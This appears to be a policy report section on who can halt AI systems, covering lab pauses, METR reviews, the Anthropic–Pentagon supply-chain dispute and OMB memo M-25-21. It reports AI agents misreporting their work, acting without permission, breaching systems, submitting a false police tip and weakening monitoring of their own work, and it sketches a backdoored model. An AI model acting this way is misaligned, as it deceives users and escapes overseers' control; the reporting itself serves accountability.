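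When one department both builds and runs a system, its failures as builder and as operator are hard to separate. The department made a design mistake when it chose the formula, and a far more expensive operating mistake when it defended the formula after lawyers had objected. A private contractor might conceivably have refused to build the scheme, but if its fee had depended on the debts recovered, it would have had even less reason to object than the department did.

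### Restraint at frontier AI companies in 2026

Frontier AI developers can stop their own models more easily than Fujitsu could have stopped a prosecution, because they own the software, usually host it and decide when to release it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sell to governments, each held back work they could have continued.

OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says it used the time to isolate its training systems better, monitor them more widely and strengthen its alignment training, which teaches a model to do what people intend. It then resumed smaller experiments under stricter controls. It held back some larger reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards, and restarted the biggest on August 28.

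On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, which it was preparing to release, had "critical" cyber capabilities. A model at that level could potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected computer systems without step-by-step human help. OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It released Astra on September 3, after a delay of some weeks. At first only a limited set of organisations had access, and OpenAI kept the model's most powerful cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

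OpenAI went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. On September 28, it scrapped the release it had planned for October. Zeff (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest with users than they were about what it had and had not done. She said it also pushed ahead without permission more often, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

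This is good evidence against the view that a builder with a commercial interest will always wait too long. OpenAI had a finished model, a launch date and a close rival. But its decision was easier than a shutdown because the older Astra was still on sale, so OpenAI lost only the extra income a better model would have brought. The decision was also easier because an agent that misleads its users does much of its damage to paying customers, who can leave. A builder has less reason to worry about a benefits system that refuses eligible people, because those people are not its customers.

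Anthropic made its most expensive pause later in the year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Amodei wanted time to protect the model's files from theft and improve its alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to safety and related projects.

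Outsiders found the delay hard to assess. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong. One reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use its computers for later stages anyway. Another thought a whistleblower would come forward if the claim were false. The first reader's question is fair, because outsiders would need access to the company's schedules and computing records to tell a planned gap from a real sacrifice.

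In October Anthropic also cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) describes how the company's Claude models had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites. Of all these measures, this cutoff is the closest to stopping one function of a running system. Its consequences were fairly small, since it disrupted Anthropic's own tests and no customer lost a service.

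Competition makes such decisions harder. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI announced a pause in some of its work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to go public. By late September, both had reported slowing some reinforcement learning.

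The political communication scholar Dave Karpf doubts that companies in this position should judge themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing its share offering when Amodei called for a slower pace. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but he still objects because a sincere chief executive can be replaced, outvoted or overtaken by a less careful rival.

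### Problems that came to light months later

The same two companies were slow to tell outsiders about some of their failures. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

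In July a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the police system marked it as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Neither incident did much damage, but in both cases the people affected could not respond because they did not know what had happened.

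A builder may also fail to notice a problem itself. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An evaluation partner had built the tests, and Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a mistake in the set-up, it was online. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company searched for such cases:

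1. It used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found the three incidents.
2. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff came across a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January.
3. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those.
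4. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Anthropic had the evidence of the January break-in for about seven months before it noticed. It found the missing transcripts only because an outsider was going to read them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, points out that the company's August risk report also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. Builders know their systems best in the sense that they have the records, but with hundreds of millions of transcripts, they may not know what the records contain.

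Monitoring is even harder when the system interferes with it, as some AI agents did in 2026 by weakening the monitoring of their own work.

### What METR could check at Anthropic

Anthropic's risk report let outsiders test a developer's judgement of its own models. On October 20, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It covers Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody had given them.

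Jurkovic and colleagues thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

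The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could not check the report against the company's logs. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. That right gave the company an advantage, even though it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR got much more access for its next assessment but could publish less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how far AI was speeding up the company's research, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what kind of evidence was missing.

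| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal risk report | The private report and extensive other internal data |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| METR's view of the risk | Probably low | Low |
| METR's main reservation | The report's evidence was too weak to rule out misalignment | The models may already have crossed a warning threshold |

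The warning threshold in the last row concerns AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already passed the early warning threshold. This is a problem for any rule under which a builder promises to stop at a certain point, because when the evidence is ambiguous, the builder and an informed outsider can disagree about whether the system has reached that point.

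Critics question how independent METR is. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. METR itself says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties would probably have to give up an audit. Still, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic on important points, and its staff's friendships may be part of the reason Anthropic gave it access. Gyges's criticism about authority is stronger, because METR could not have made Anthropic stop anything.

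In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standard claims that outsiders could test. She also notes that a model may do well on a safety test because it learned in training to beat the test. If she is right, outsiders can currently check what a company did, such as suspending internet access or delaying a training run, better than they can check how dangerous its models are.

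That would already be useful to a government. An outside evaluator with METR's access and a government's legal powers could probably also measure how many claims a benefits system had wrongly refused.

### Who can say no inside the companies

OpenAI and Anthropic each have an internal body that is supposed to put safety before profit. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is made up of board members. The company said in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that executives would brief the committee on safety tests for major models, and that the committee could delay a release until its concerns were addressed. When OpenAI reorganised its business in 2025, it agreed with California's attorney general that the committee would keep the power to halt a release.

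Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works less directly. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. They choose some of its directors and are meant to eventually choose a majority of the board. The trust can get a model switched off only by appointing directors who might do it or replacing directors who refuse. Anthropic's own description, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), says that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

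A government customer should not treat either body as an overseer. Both belong to the builder, and both depend heavily on its managers for information, as the board of Barings did. They also meet too rarely to deal with a fault that is already doing damage. They are better suited to large decisions that can wait a few weeks, such as whether to release a model. They may be valuable there because they give an engineer with an unwelcome test result someone to take it to.

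For faster decisions, the companies rely on tests and software. OpenAI says a new model must pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it internally. The company also monitors everything that Astra and similar models do during internal work, including their written reasoning, and has said it aims to have the most severe cases trigger an automatic shutdown. Anthropic has its own review before internal use, and its *Risk Report* (2026) covers both that review and its monitoring.

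Automatic shutdown would remove the temptation to wait, as it does for rockets. But the government approves a rocket's limits before launch, while the builder would set the limits for an AI system. If they were too strict, a false alarm could cut off an agency in the middle of its work, and the agency might not know why. An agency would therefore want to know in advance what triggers a shutdown, and to practise switching to its fallback.

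### Why timely stops leave few traces

Nearly all the cases above became public because something went badly wrong or because a company chose to announce what it had done, so they are a poor guide to how often builders stop a faulty system in time. Suppose that 100 systems develop serious faults and their builders promptly stop 90 of them. If one in ten of those stops becomes public, along with nine of the ten failures to stop, the public will hear of nine stops and nine failures. Builders would seem to fail half the time, when they failed one time in ten.

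Zeff called the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra a rare case of a major developer dropping a model for safety reasons. Such decisions may be rare, but this one was also unusually visible because the launch was only days or weeks away. A developer that abandons a model after a bad test in its third week has no launch to cancel, and journalists have little to report. Ordinary government systems get even less attention. The Social Security Administration's anti-fraud check for telephone claims might have disappeared with almost no public record if two senators had not been campaigning against the agency's plans.

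The public record can also make owners and developers look more cautious than they were. A company that is about to sell shares has good reason to publicise its restraint and no reason to publicise a warning it ignored. Some failures to stop a system also stay hidden for years. The 2018 advice on Robodebt came out only because a royal commission could see documents that legal privilege and cabinet confidentiality normally protect. No comparable inquiry has examined a frontier developer, so nobody outside these companies knows how many warnings their staff have left in draft.

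## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over vendor control

In most of the cases so far, somebody should have stopped a system and did not. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, worried instead that Anthropic might disable or alter its Claude models while the armed forces were using them. Anthropic said it had no means of doing so. By the end of September, two federal courts had issued opposite rulings on the government's treatment of the company.

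The dispute conflated three powers over a government's AI system, any of which a builder might have without the others. A contract might let the builder forbid certain uses. The builder might have the technical means to disable a model that is already running. It might influence how later versions behave, because it trains them.

### Two limits and a demand

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out this history from mostly undisputed facts. Anthropic let the military use Claude in ways that ordinary customers could not, such as for offensive cyber operations. But it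 prohibited using Claude for the mass surveillance of Americans or for "lethal autonomous warfare", in which an AI system could pick and strike a target by itself.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

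Under such a term, a supplier cannot forbid anything that the law permits. This matters most where the law is older than the technology. If an agency may lawfully buy location records from a data broker, a few analysts could use them to follow a few dozen people, but an AI system could profile everyone in them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law did not address.

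A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, nor autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's limits would rarely have restricted the Pentagon. But the two sides could still have disagreed about what counted as "mass" surveillance or human involvement, and the Pentagon did not want to have to follow a supplier's interpretation of those terms.

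### From a deadline to a ban

When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon shut a company out of sensitive contracts. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because applying the label would imply that Anthropic was a danger to national security, while using the Act would imply that it was essential.

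Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. The next afternoon, President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic.

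Hegseth signed the formal papers on March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day. He relied on two laws, Section 3252 of Title 10 and Section 4713 of Title 41 of the US Code. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Some civilian agencies acted within hours of Trump's order. The government's personnel office blocked Claude, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, suspended the models on a shared government platform. On March 2 the health department told employees to work out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives.

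So while officials warned that Anthropic might cut them off, the government was the one that switched Claude off.

### Why Anthropic could not switch Claude off

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, gave the Pentagon's reasons for the designation in a four-page memo dated March 2. He warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought the military had crossed one of Anthropic's limits. He also feared that the model could drift, meaning get worse as Anthropic fed it new data.

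Anthropic answered with declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public-sector work. They explained why the company could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the Pentagon had deployed it:

- A model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, stay fixed after training. Claude therefore cannot drift. To change it, Anthropic must train a new model, and the Pentagon must agree to install it.
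- Anthropic only delivers the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. It has no access to the copy they run.
- The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before approving it, using prompts that resemble real tasks. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.
- Anthropic cannot see what military users ask. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the company cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot intervene.

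No technical mechanism enforced the contractual limits either. If an officer had used Claude for a forbidden purpose, Anthropic could not have seen it or cut off the service.

The government produced no evidence to the contrary. On March 17 Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to "alter or even shut off" Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

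Anthropic's evidence came from its own executives, so it is weaker than an independent inspection would be. But the Pentagon and its contractors ran the systems, so the government was in a good position to find any remote connection Anthropic had kept, and it had a strong reason to tell the judge about one.

The finding applies only to models supplied in this way. Anthropic's safeguards for the commercial version of Claude can detect and sometimes interrupt activity that the company considers harmful. In 2025, a commercial Claude model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to resolve the problem.

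### The next model

Without the shutdown claim, the government relied on the risk that Anthropic might "poison" a future version by training it to behave badly in ways that tests would miss. Its lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

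This argument has some merit. Suppose a builder trained a model to give slightly worse advice whenever a prompt mentioned a certain port. Testers who never typed the port's name would find nothing wrong, so testing reduces the risk of such tampering but cannot remove it.

But the same is true of every vendor. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so replacing Anthropic with a rival would not solve the problem. The Pentagon also decides when to install a new version. It offered no evidence that its own tests were inadequate, and it did not claim that its audit of Anthropic's software had found anything malicious.

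The "any lawful use" contract term that Hegseth demanded would not have protected the Pentagon from sabotage either, because a company that meant to poison its model could sign the contract and do it anyway. The government admitted this when it told the court that its concern existed regardless of its contractual rights.

| Power | Did Anthropic have it over the Pentagon's Claude? | What the Pentagon could do |
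|---|---|---|
| Forbid a use by contract | Yes, for two uses | Reject the terms and buy from somebody else |
| Disable or alter a running model | No, on the undisputed evidence | Keep its own fixed copy |
| Influence a later version | Yes, like any builder | Test the new version, or keep the old one |

A builder that can withhold its next model has some hold-up power even without a shutdown switch, because keeping the old version gets less attractive as better models come out. The record does not show Anthropic using this power to win new concessions. It was defending terms that the Pentagon had accepted for two years. Hegseth demanded a change and backed the demand with a threat to the company's other business.

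### A telephone call in an emergency

Michael also wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that he was referring to a meeting on December 4, 2025, where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, described this as an offer to allow exceptions. She found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

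Allowing exceptions by phone was a concession compared with a complete ban, but it was a veto compared with "any lawful use", because a commander would need a company executive's permission for a lawful action. If missiles were ten minutes from a city and a commander wanted Claude to direct the defences without a person approving each shot, an unanswered call to Anthropic would force the commander to break the contract or risk the city. Anthropic could not have stopped the model from running, but few officers would want to settle a contract question at that moment.

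Dual control works worst in a case like this, where people could die while waiting for the second holder to act. Anthropic and the Pentagon could have reduced the problem by agreeing on narrow exceptions in advance.

Michael's other example was that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to a software contractor. The court record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the legality of the operation or something else. Anthropic did not try to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it. A supplier can have good reason to ask such a question, particularly if it thinks its product may fail, but during a military operation the customer may hear the question as a warning.

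### The August ruling in California

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Congress requires challenges under Section 4713 to go directly to a federal appeals court in Washington. In the California case, Judge Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26 while the case continued. On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Officials do not normally seek a deal with a company they suspect of sabotage. Lin also found that the government should have told Anthropic its reasons before the designation took effect. The company could then have corrected the mistake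 about remote access.

Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. In Lin's reading, Congress was concerned with covert acts, and a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

The Pentagon had also skipped some of its own safeguards. Hegseth had to determine that milder measures were not reasonably available, but the record contained no discussion of any. The Pentagon's rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, saying his office had taken over such assessments for AI. The official seeking a concession from Anthropic therefore also judged how dangerous the company's refusal was. An assessor outside the negotiations might have asked Anthropic's engineers about the claim of a remote shutdown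 before endorsing it.

Lin set aside the designation under Section 3252. She held that nine agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, had unlawfully cut off Claude. In this report's terms, these were wrongful stops by the operators. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for telling contractors to end all business with Anthropic.

The legal update *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers had told the court the Section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system. The Pentagon could still forbid that use by other means. But if it truly feared a poisoned model, this was a large gap, because such a model could put a hidden flaw in the code it wrote.

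### The September ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit appeals court had signalled caution in April when it refused to suspend the other designation. In a passage quoted by MeriTalk, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military AI purchases during an active conflict.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined, gives three main reasons why the Pentagon could see a risk in Claude. First, Anthropic trains restrictions into the model. Second, those restrictions had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users more than once. Third, the dispute over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and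 intended".

None of these reasons depends on a remote switch. If a model refuses a lawful request during a mission, the user loses its help even if no one at the company intended it. This is the majority's best point, and Lin's finding about remote access does not refute it.

It is less clear how much this supports the exclusion. The refusals at the CDC came from a commercial model and were fixable. The Pentagon can also look for unexpected refusals in testing, which it can't do for a hidden trigger. At the hearing in May, Katsas said that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic could agree with both statements, since Claude's unpredictability was the company's main reason for keeping the model out of autonomous weapons.

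Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice on Anthropic's part. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's online case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, says she argued in her dissent that Anthropic "did fall within" the law's definition of a supply chain risk. This is probably an error for "did not", because that argument would support the Pentagon, which she voted against, and it contradicts her remarks at the hearing.

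### Different laws, and some real disagreement

Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its appeal brief that the designations rested on "different statutory authority". This partly explains why the rulings differed.

| | California, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously add a function or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add a function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
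| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Should have come first | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

An American company that bargains hard is certainly a "person" but is hard to call an "adversary". In everyday English, training a model to refuse certain tasks is closer to manipulating a product than to subverting it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. Both definitions put the broad verb at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, which favours reading that verb more narrowly.

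The courts disagreed on the constitutional claims. Looking at largely the same events, Lin saw retaliation for speech, while Katsas saw a failed contract negotiation. Both descriptions fit part of the record. Hegseth set his deadline over a contract term, but he and Trump announced the punishment in posts about arrogance and politics. The wider measures, such as the ban on use by civilian agencies, are harder to explain as part of a dispute over a Pentagon contract.

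Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its vendor, and Judge Katsas decided that Hegseth had stayed within his powers. Neither court decided, or was asked to decide, who should be able to shut Claude down if it began making dangerous mistakes and Anthropic and the military disagreed about whether to do so.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

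The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably rehear the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favoured the executive, but those are few cases to base a forecast on. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department.

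### The case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is about democracy and does not depend on any hidden switch. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws of war and surveillance, and both can lose office if they misuse a weapon, whereas nobody elected Amodei. Thayer, who filed a brief for the Pentagon's side, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential AI vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses". A commander may plan around a missing tool, but it is much harder to plan around one that might become unavailable after a dispute over what a contract means.

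The argument would apply to any vendor, whatever its politics or motives. If Anthropic may forbid the use of its model for mass surveillance, another company could forbid its model from helping to defend an ally that its owner dislikes. People who approve of Anthropic's two limits should ask whether they would accept a chief executive they distrust having the same power.

Anthropic's best argument is that a builder knows where its model fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". He believed that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably and that a mistake could kill people. A general cannot learn this from the law, because a lawful use of the software can still be unsafe.

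A builder's technical expertise supports the limit on weapons better than the limit on surveillance. Anthropic did raise a technical concern about surveillance, that Claude might gather more about Americans than the user intended. But its main objection was that the law had not caught up with AI, and a builder has no special expertise in law. The company also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Those values may be good, but they don't give the company a better claim to decide than Congress has.

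Even on weapons, knowing about a fault does not settle who should make the final decision. An aircraft manufacturer can tell an air force that a jet is unsafe above a certain speed, and the air force can still choose to fly faster in an emergency and take responsibility for the result. Anthropic wanted its warning to be binding. The Pentagon could have treated the warning as advice, kept the final decision and recorded its reasons for any exception, but neither side seems to have offered exactly that arrangement.

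The punishment is much harder to defend than the demand. A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from a competitor, as Hegseth said he could. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would have cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with doubts, which other builders will have noticed. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that the appeals ruling exposes US firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

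Measures meant to keep a supplier from wrongly shutting down a system can also discourage builders from reporting faults that would justify a shutdown. Suppose an engineer at another company finds that its targeting model confuses ambulances with trucks at dusk. If telling the Pentagon might get the company labelled a security risk, managers have a reason to withhold the finding, and the model keeps running.

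### Starlink, and a clause for other agencies

A supplier that runs a service itself can interfere with how a customer uses it. Ukraine's army relied heavily on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. That year Ukraine asked for coverage near Crimea to attack the Russian fleet there. Musk refused, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. In October 2022 he also said the company could not pay for the service indefinitely, but reversed himself the next day.

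Ukraine had no copy of Starlink to run for itself. SpaceX controlled the satellites and could decide where the service worked, so one businessman's judgement about escalation limited a government's military options. Even if his judgement was right, it is understandable that the Pentagon would not want to depend on it. The remark about payment came closer to hold-up, since Ukraine could not have replaced the service quickly.

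The Pentagon had already avoided the worst of this with Claude by running fixed copies. Many civilian agencies are more exposed because they buy AI as a hosted service. GSA proposed a standard contract clause for AI suppliers in March 2026 and issued a revised draft in June. The March version would have let agencies use a supplier's AI for any lawful government purpose and barred the system from refusing a task because of the supplier's own discretionary policies.

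Such a clause would deal with contractual limits and, formally, with refusals that the builder trains into the model. But signing it would not remove those refusals from the model, so the agency would still have to test for them. A blanket ban on refusals could also prohibit useful ones. If a benefits model declines to decide a case because the medical file is missing, it is following its supplier's policy and protecting the applicant.

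A right to every lawful use is also of little help when a hosted system fails or its supplier withdraws it.

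## Who may stop a government AI system under present rules

A civilian US agency that uses AI to make important decisions about people must stop the system if certain safeguards are missing. This duty comes from OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo better known as M-25-21. The memo gives the company that built the system no part in the decision, and it doesn't name the official who must give the order.

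M-25-21 replaced guidance from the Biden administration in April 2025. The Federation of American Scientists describes the newer approach as more flexible and more agency-driven. OMB's later *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) advises agencies to check even free open-source language models against M-25-21, and a presidential memo of June 2026 cites it as a model for national security systems.

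### Which systems the US memo covers

The safeguards apply only to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to government services. An AI system can be high-impact even if a person approves each decision. The memo presumes that some uses are high-impact, including judging benefit claims, detecting benefit fraud and allocating care under public insurance. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report each high-impact use individually.

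An agency can reject the presumption that a listed use is high-impact, but the responsible official must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule the official at any time. The words "principal basis" leave a lot of room for argument. Screening job applicants is on the list, for example. But FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office said in August 2026 that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably falls outside the stricter category. A benefits agency could similarly argue that its scores only assist caseworkers, even if the caseworkers almost always follow them.

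The memo would not cover many of the systems described so far. It binds federal agencies, not the states that run Medicaid and food aid. It also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a fixed formula like the one that produced Robodebt's false debts would not count as AI.

Pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards if they are of "limited scale and duration" and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. People should be able to opt out where possible, and the agency must still apply the safeguards where practicable. The memo does not define "limited". Six years would be a long time to call "limited" if CMS ever relied on the exemption for Medicare's WISeR pilot.

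### When an agency must stop, and who can excuse it

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document their safeguards for high-impact AI. They must test a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its users, provide human oversight and offer appeals where appropriate. If a use does not meet these requirements, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. The agency must also have a plan for suspending a system that performs badly, and must stop using one whose risks it cannot properly reduce.

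The first duty is the clearest, but it depends on procedure. An agency could test its system, train its staff and set up appeals, then find from a sample that 12% of refusals are wrong. It may still have met every minimum requirement. It would have to stop only if it judged that performance was not "at an appropriate level", and the memo sets no figure for that level. An agency could set one in its own plan, as a state sets the risk limit for an election audit.

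The chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system, but only after finding in writing that applying the safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision, must renew each waiver every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency also has to publish a summary. These conditions make a waiver hard to hide, but nobody outside the agency has to approve it.

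The same officer must also promote AI within the agency. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar double duty before Congress split it. An agency head can also give the job to the chief information officer, whose staff may have built the system.

Before an agency starts using a high-impact system, M-25-21 requires a reviewer who had no part in developing it to look for gaps in the impact assessment. The reviewer works for the same agency, however, and has no veto. The comments go to the official who decides whether to accept the risk, and that official can accept it despite the reviewer's objections.

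The memo gives vendors some influence over the evidence. An agency without access to a system's code or data can test it by sending questions and studying the answers, or it can give test cases to the vendor, which runs them and reports the results. The Gujarat audits suggest choosing the first method, or at least having someone else repeat part of the vendor's test.

### A benefits system in a US agency

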